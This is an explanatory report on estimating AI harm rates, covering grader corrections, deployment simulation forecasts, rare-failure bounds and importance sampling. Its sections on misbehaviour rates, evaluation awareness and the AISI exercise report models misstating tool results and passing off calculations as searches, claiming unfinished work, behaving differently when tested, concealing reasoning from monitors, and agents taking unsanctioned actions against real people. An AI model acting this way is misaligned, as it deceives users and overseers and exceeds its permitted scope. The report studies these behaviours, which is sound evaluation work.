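In the 2024 preprint of his paper, Habli writes that risk is a social construct, "not an objective truth to be discovered and calculated". He says it is influenced by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data and how people will use the system. He thinks the difficulty is worse for general-purpose AI, because developers often avoid specifying its purpose, and the organisations that deploy it often can't examine the model or its training data.

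There are other reasons to doubt that the probability is objective. Long-run frequencies and propensities require a stable arrangement, but developers update models, users find new uses for them, and attackers look for weaknesses that the latest defences have left. Some harms have also never happened. Gasiola and colleagues mention the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon as an event too rare or too far in the future for anyone to measure its probability.

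The best reply is that a frequency for a stated population and period is a fact even if nobody knows it. Last year, the chatbot's answers contributed to bleeds in some definite number of adults on warfarin. A hospital that doesn't know how its patients use the chatbot can't tell what that number is, but this doesn't make the number a social construct. People use their values to decide whether nausea counts, or whose bleeding does, but these choices are part of the specification. Two assessors who accept the same specification should arrive at the same count, whatever they think of chatbots.

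This seems right for most past harms, though "contributed" is open to some dispute. Two doctors may disagree about whether a man would have taken ibuprofen without the chatbot's advice. How sure they must be to count his case is partly a value judgement, because a stricter standard wrongly attributes fewer harms to the chatbot but misses more of the harms it contributed to. The specification can set the standard, but it can't cover every case.

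The reply is much weaker for the future. Next year's frequency will be a fact too, but the hospital has to decide now, and last year's count is a good guide only if conditions stay similar. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, a paper on machines such as driverless cars and robots, show what has to stay the same. They define the remaining risk as

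*E*<sub>*P*(*x*; φ, π)</sub>[*f*(*x*)],

where *x* is a scenario, such as one drive through a city, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. *P* describes how often each scenario occurs, given the behaviour of the system (φ) and of its environment (π). The formula is therefore an average over scenarios, and it can change even if the system doesn't.

For example, suppose the medicines chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in 100 questions that misspell a drug's name and to one in 100,000 other questions. If 1% of questions contain such a misspelling, it gives about 11 harmful answers per 100,000 questions. If more people start typing on their phones, the share of misspelled questions might rise to 10%. The chatbot would then give about 101 harmful answers per 100,000 questions, so the risk would be about nine times higher even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

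He and colleagues separate parts of the environment that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather, from parts that react to it. An assessor can use past records to estimate how often it rains. Attackers react to defences, so the paper recommends assuming a reasonable worst case, within limits set by law and knowledge of the field. The resulting figure estimates how often a system fails under attack. It doesn't forecast how many people will be harmed, because it doesn't include how often attacks will happen. Habli has a point here, because the assessor must judge which worst case is reasonable.

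### Chance and ignorance

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the system and some from the assessor's ignorance about it. Suppose chatbot A answers 5% of warfarin questions wrongly, at random, as thousands of tests have confirmed. Chatbot B answers all of them wrongly if its developer forgot to include a table of drug interactions, and all of them correctly otherwise. The assessor is 5% confident that the developer forgot. For the next patient, the probability of a wrong answer is 5% with either chatbot. But one test question would show whether B's answers are wrong, while a thousand more tests of A would leave its next answer as uncertain as before.

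Gasiola and colleagues call the uncertainty about A *aleatoric* and the uncertainty about B *epistemic*. An assessor should report a 5% error rate for A, but a 5% probability of a 100% error rate for B. The hospital can then see that it should test B before doing anything else.

Confusing uncertainty about an outcome with uncertainty about its probability can produce strange margins of error. Dawid criticises an argument by Hart and colleagues about tools that predict whether a person will become violent. Hart and colleagues imagine a card player who wins unless he draws a diamond, and calculate a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. But the probability of winning that deal is known to be 75%, and only the card is uncertain. Similarly, an assessor who has measured A's error rate well shouldn't widen the margin merely because the next question comes from one patient. Doubt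 about whether this patient's question resembles the test questions would be a good reason to widen it.

How much of the uncertainty counts as chance depends on how much the assessor takes as known. Dawid notes that someone who knew enough about the molecules in a coin, a thumb and the air might be able to predict every toss. For an AI system, "chance" is best understood as the uncertainty that would remain if the assessor knew everything in the specification.

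### When nobody has seen the harm

An observed harm frequency of zero doesn't prove that the probability of harm is zero. Suppose the agent has run 1,000 times and has never destroyed an account. An agent that destroyed accounts in one run in 10,000 would produce the same record about 90% of the time.

Instead of reporting a probability of zero, a frequentist can give an upper bound, which Gasiola and colleagues mention as a cautious option. The 95% upper bound, here about three in 1,000 runs, is the harm rate at which a record with no harm would turn up only 5% of the time. The method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of such tests, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below the bound. Fewer runs give a higher bound, so a provider can't improve its figure by collecting less data.

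A Bayesian starts with a degree of belief about the rate, called a *prior*, and updates it with the data. A simple way is to start with imaginary runs and add the real ones. If they start with one harmful and one harmless run, then after 1,000 real runs without harm the estimate is 1 in 1,002. If experience with similar agents suggests starting with one harmful run and 9,999 harmless ones, the estimate is 1 in 11,000.

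The same data therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 11, which is a reason to publish the prior and show the result under several others. The bound needs no prior, but it can't use what the assessor knows about similar agents. Both methods also assume that future runs will resemble the 1,000 already observed, and neither helps much with an attack nobody has tried.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

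An assessor should claim only the kind of probability that the evidence supports, and state what else a forecast would need.

| Evidence | What it supports directly | What a forecast for next year also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of harm in use | A frequency for the people and period counted | Reasons to expect that the system, its users and its attackers will stay similar |
| Tests | A propensity of the tested version to misbehave under the test conditions | Evidence that the tests resemble real use, and an estimate of how often misbehaviour leads to harm |
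| Expert judgement | A degree of belief | The expert's reasons, and a record of how well earlier forecasts matched events |

The middle row applies to simulations too. He and colleagues warn that simulations may underestimate risk, because the simulated system and surroundings differ from the real ones. A forecast that combines all three kinds of evidence is a degree of belief, even if most of its inputs are counts. The assessor should publish the counts and test results beside it, so that readers who disagree with the expert can substitute their own judgement and recalculate.

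## Estimating how often a system misbehaves before release

Before release, an assessor can estimate how often a system will misbehave by running it on a sample of cases that resemble real use, grading the results and calculating a rate with an uncertainty interval. The assessor then needs to correct the rate for graders' mistakes. The result predicts behaviour in use only if the cases and settings are realistic and the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

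### Drawing cases and calculating a rate

Suppose the provider of the medicines chatbot has trained a new model and draws 2,000 questions at random from a log of those that people on warfarin asked the old one. A random draw keeps misspelled drug names and confusing follow-up questions in the proportions people send them, whereas a pharmacist who made up 2,000 questions would probably write clear ones. The draw also has to fit the unit of exposure. Giving every message the same chance of selection produces a rate per message, so people who write often count for more. Drawing people first, and then one message from each, gives everyone equal weight.

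The provider runs the new model with the instructions and safeguards that users will get, including the pharmacist's list of dangerous drug pairs. If the provider can grade only 2,000 replies, asking 2,000 questions once each gives a more precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves than asking 200 questions ten times each. This is true even though replies to the same question vary, because ten replies to one question give little information about the other questions. A pharmacist or another language model then labels each reply using a rule that the provider wrote beforehand.

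Suppose 12 replies are harmful, a rate of 0.6%. Another draw might easily have given 8 or 17, so the provider should report an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small rates. If *k* of *n* replies are harmful and *p* = *k*/*n*, its 95% limits are

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*),

which here gives 0.34% to 1.05%. Halving the width takes about four times as many questions.

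This interval is too narrow if the questions come in clusters, for example if 300 people asked all 2,000 and the chatbot repeats its errors with the same person. The provider can allow for this with a *bootstrap*. It draws 300 people at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate from their questions. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Neither interval corrects for testing on questions that don't represent what users will ask after release.

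### Why hard prompts don't give a rate

Developers often test models on prompts chosen for their difficulty, which is an efficient way to find failures. OpenAI takes its "Challenging Prompts" from real conversations in which its models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in response to 16.9% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in actual use. A thousand of these prompts would therefore give developers about 170 failures to study, while a thousand ordinary messages would most likely give none.

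The failure rate on hard prompts can't be converted into the rate in use by dividing by a constant, because the ratio between them varies by type of content. The rate on hard prompts was about 1,200 times the rate in use for violent content, but about 150 times for hateful content (5.7% against 39 per 100,000). GPT-5.4 never failed on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, yet it failed in this category in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, states that error rates on hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

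Hard prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new chatbot each fail on a different 1% of questions. A test made up of the questions the old chatbot failed will make the new one look almost perfect. In the Astra report, OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the low scores of two older models on one set of adversarial prompts, which attackers had designed to break earlier models.

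A set of hard prompts can help estimate how often a system misbehaves in use if the assessor knows how often users send each kind of prompt. Assessors usually don't know this, and sampling ordinary prompts is simpler.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI calls its version of this approach Deployment Simulation. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and has the new model write the next reply. For example, if the chosen message asks about ibuprofen and the user mentioned warfarin earlier, the new model gets both messages.

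The team searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and finalises a grader's instructions for each kind it wants to track. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the observed rate with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the results of a web search. They included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore cover only part of how customers use OpenAI's models.

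For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at how often the model misbehaved in use. The results below use the April forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been either about 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were far larger. The table shows five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

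| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

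The simulation predicted the threefold increase in the top row almost exactly, but its prediction for the bottom row was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts would beat the assumption that rates stay the same from one model to the next. The results didn't support this. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average, under a scoring rule that penalises forecasts for assigning low probability to the observed counts. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the assumption of no change hard to beat.

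The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes. But nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change this much, so developers can't trust the simulation only for those.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts is more favourable to the simulation. Again counting only changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed the test, so it couldn't indicate a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

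The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's exact rates more accurately than the hard-prompt method did for six of nine behaviours. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

#### A failure that other tests had missed

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking, *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. A collection of earlier models' failures is unlikely to reveal a behaviour that none of those models had. When Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed it before release. This is limited evidence that the search would find other new behaviours, because it found only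 one, which was fairly common, and did so in hindsight.

The simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21 for GPT-5.4. It seems to be easier to find that a model does something than to estimate how often it does it.

#### Where the errors came from

The forecasts could have been wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran the model differently from ChatGPT. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from its misbehavior rates in real use had to come mainly from the simulation. Differences between the simulation and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's,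 which they have since fixed.

Changes in what people ask still matter. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would probably have improved the forecasts.

Agents are harder to simulate. The bookkeeper's agent can't safely repeat last month's work on the real server, because it might delete the accounts during the test. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

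Another model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult aids such as the original session and a copy of the code. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single judge and doesn't establish that forecasts for agents are accurate.

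Even for chat, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so measuring them requires other methods.

### What outsiders can estimate from public conversations

Only developers have the private conversations that Deployment Simulation needs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in actual use.

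For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates from conversations that were two or three years old were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. That is surprisingly accurate given the age of the conversations and that about two thirds of them contained at most two messages from the user. Individual estimates can be much less accurate. Across the five models, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in use, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with a rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

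An outsider can use such figures to distinguish common failures from rare ones and, to some extent, to compare models. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also can't see the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. It reduced accuracy much more when the grader had to detect whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, which is easier to judge from the model's reasoning.

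WildChat is a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. An outsider would learn almost nothing from WildChat about how often the bookkeeper's agent deletes the wrong folder.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Anthropic's testing tool Petri had also scored 11 of these models, and the WildChat results and Petri scores ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether the agreement means that WildChat results also reflect serious problems or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures.

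The researchers also worried that GPT-5.4, which they used as a grader, might favour OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI grader produced almost the same ranking, but it could share that bias. A ranking also doesn't show how often each model misbehaves. Outsiders can estimate those rates for another company's models, but they can't check the estimates unless the company publishes the rates it observes in use.

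### When a model recognises a test

Realistic cases are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent deletes files without approval in 2% of ordinary runs but in 0.1% of runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in use. Running more of the same tests would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

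Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test, and they searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the cases | Classified as a test | States that it is a test of alignment | Reasons about oversight |
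|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

On all three measures, replayed conversations were much closer to real use than the tests for scheming and reward hacking were. The separate copy often recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice it while working, and noticing it may not change what the model does.

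An automated monitor rated how much reasoning about oversight influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.05 in replayed conversations. The monitor based its ratings on the model's written reasoning and actions. Comparing how often the model misbehaves with and without signs that it is being tested would measure this influence directly.

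All this is less informative if models leave what they notice out of their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found more evaluation awareness in Astra. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way.

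### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate combines the harmful replies it catches with its false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

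Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as graders. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity flags 0.10% of the chatbot's replies. The true rate is then (0.0010 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1), or about 0.063%. In 100,000 replies, the grader flags 100. About 50 of these are false alarms, because it wrongly flags 0.05% of the nearly 100,000 harmless replies. The other 50 are harmful, and because the grader catches only 80% of harmful replies, there are about 63 harmful replies in total.

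When harm is rare, the answer depends heavily on specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms among the 100 flags | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | about 10 | 0.11% |
| 99.95% | about 50 | 0.063% |
| 99.90% | about 100 | 0% |

Few assessors know a grader's specificity this precisely. If a pharmacist checked 2,000 harmless replies and found one false alarm, the estimated specificity would be 99.95%, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.01% to 0.28%. At the upper end, the corrected rate would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because specificity there was estimated from three labels.

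It takes less work for the pharmacist to check all 100 flagged replies. If 50 really are harmful, dividing 50 by the sensitivity of 80% gives the same estimate of 63 harmful replies, without having to estimate the specificity. The sensitivity still needs checking, because nobody has looked at the replies that the grader passed.

Sensitivity can be very low. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic check had flagged none of the conversations. The formula can't correct for this, because when the flagged rate is zero, the corrected rate is never above zero.

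A language model graded a larger set of 220 conversations and noted a suspected fault in 125. But the automatic check didn't use the model's notes or scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. An assessor should therefore measure sensitivity using the flags that count toward the rate, not the faults the grader notes.

The interval should also reflect uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, shows how to do this. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity). The researchers ran a bootstrap that resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for sensitivity and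 specificity consistent with those counts.

Sensitivity measured on one model may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing these figures requires assuming the grader performs equally well on both models. That assumption is doubtful for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a grader relied on the chain of thought and caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Nothing published shows that this happened, and Astra also did better in other alignment tests, but the flag counts alone don't rule it out.

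The accuracy of Deployment Simulation has a similar limit because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast will match the rate measured in use, but both will be half the true rate. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well the simulation predicts how often the graders will flag misbehavior after release.

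### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%). This rate should not be taken as an estimate for agents in general use.

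One reason is that the figure pools very different models. The report's counts imply these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less often, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even if the models themselves were unchanged.

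The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open access to the internet because it wanted to measure the limits of the models' abilities. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI writes that the models aren't commercially available in these configurations, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

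Even for this exercise alone, the 8.2% rate is more uncertain than its interval indicates. The Wilson formula assumes that the runs are independent, but one agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. A rate per action would exaggerate the amount of evidence even more, because most of the 19 separate actions AISI counted were part of one agent's sustained effort.

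Evaluation awareness may also have affected the result, in this case by raising the rate. An agent that believes the people it deceives are part of an exercise may do things it wouldn't do to real people. AISI isn't sure how far the agents believed this.

To estimate a rate for ordinary use, AISI would need to test one model at a time, with its usual safeguards enabled, on a random sample of the tasks customers give it.

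## Estimating harms too rare to appear in tests

A random sample of ordinary tasks can measure only misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent destroys a client's accounts in one run per million. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of including no such failure. The assessor can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from these results, but justifying a claim that the rate is below that bound requires either far more testing or assumptions about failures nobody has observed.

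### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent runs would all be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails.

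A system must fail much less often than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in two million runs meets a limit of one in a million, but it would complete 3 million runs without a failure only 22% of the time. An agent that fails once in ten million runs would complete them without a failure 74% of the time.

For popular products, a test can require more replies than the product gives in a year of use. The invented chatbot with a million users answers 3.65 billion messages a year. To show that it will give fewer than one harmful reply a year on average, its provider would need about 11 billion test replies with no harmful ones among them, three times as many as its users will receive in a year.

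Measuring a rare failure rate takes more data than putting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million samples.

### Limits that aircraft and car makers met first

Aviation engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

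Requiring an aircraft system to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not excessive. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate, and an aircraft probably has many such systems.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would therefore take about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. If one person died during the test, the requirement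 would rise to about 435 million miles.

Some limits on failure rates are practical to test. For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items, and 30,000 items handled without a failure would be enough to support the claim that a robot meets it.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.32 years. They thought this exception didn't help with aircraft. It is more relevant to the bookkeeper's agent, since the agent runs once each working day and its developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. But someone must also decide whether each result is correct, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes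 longer than producing it. A pharmacist, for example, would take longer to check a reply about drug interactions than an AI system takes to write it.

Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long period of running without failures. Retraining a language model is probably worse in this respect, because it can change replies unrelated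 to the original failure.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records no failures can still show how close the system came to failing. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour the question's *elicitation probability*. An assessor can measure it by asking the question many times. If the unwanted behaviour is one exact reply, the assessor can more quickly multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each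 successive token (a word or part of a word).

The assessor then converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The score spreads out tiny probabilities that would all look like zero on an ordinary scale. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one in two becomes 0.37.

Next, the assessor takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test questions scored at least as high as each. With 1,000 questions, this is one in 1,000 for the top question, two in 1,000 for the next, and so on. The assessor fits a straight line to these ten points:

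ln(share) = *a* × score + *b*.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to fall along a roughly straight line for many distributions, though not all. To forecast the risk from the riskiest of *N* questions, the assessor uses the line to find the score that a share 1/*N* of questions should exceed, then converts that score into a probability.

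In the invented example below, a line through just two measured points replaces the fit to ten.

| Share of questions at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

No test question had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, but the riskiest of 100,000 questions would have about a 1 in 60 chance. Combining the forecast probabilities for all the questions also gives the chance of at least one harmful reply, which can be high even if no single question is very risky.

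#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 47, measured on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 235. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, though a minority were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

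Much of the error came from which requests happened to be in the sample. The researchers' forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 6 when made from a single sample. Averaging the forecasts from many samples reduced this to about 2.4, but an assessor with only one sample can't do that. In the invented example, if the measured probability for the riskiest test question had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

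Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users ask other kinds. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the sample. A forecast from 1,000 test questions to 3.65 billion messages would cover more than three million times as many. They expect the method to work for larger deployments, but this is untested.

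### Testing where failures are likely

An assessor can include more rare questions in a test than users would ask, then correct the estimate for the difference. Suppose one in 10,000 questions to the medicines chatbot concerns a rarely prescribed drug, and the chatbot answers 1% of those harmfully. This gives one harmful answer about the drug per million questions overall. The assessor tests 1,000 questions about the drug and 1,000 about everything else. Questions about the drug now make up half the test instead of one in 10,000, so each harmful answer to them counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, of a harmful answer. If the chatbot gives ten harmful answers, all about the drug, the estimate from these 2,000 questions is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in a million.

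This is *importance sampling*. If input *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in use and *Q*(*x*) in the test, the estimate is the average of

*f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

over the test inputs, where *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true rate, provided that the test can draw every input that might fail.

A single estimate can still be far too low. In the example, the 1,000 questions about everything else produced no failures, but this shows only that the failure rate on such questions is below about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the estimate. If one of them had failed, it would have counted as about two failures and raised the estimate from one in a million to one in 1,000. Importance sampling can precisely estimate the rate of failures that the assessor knew where to look for, which is easy to mistake for a precise estimate of all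 failures.

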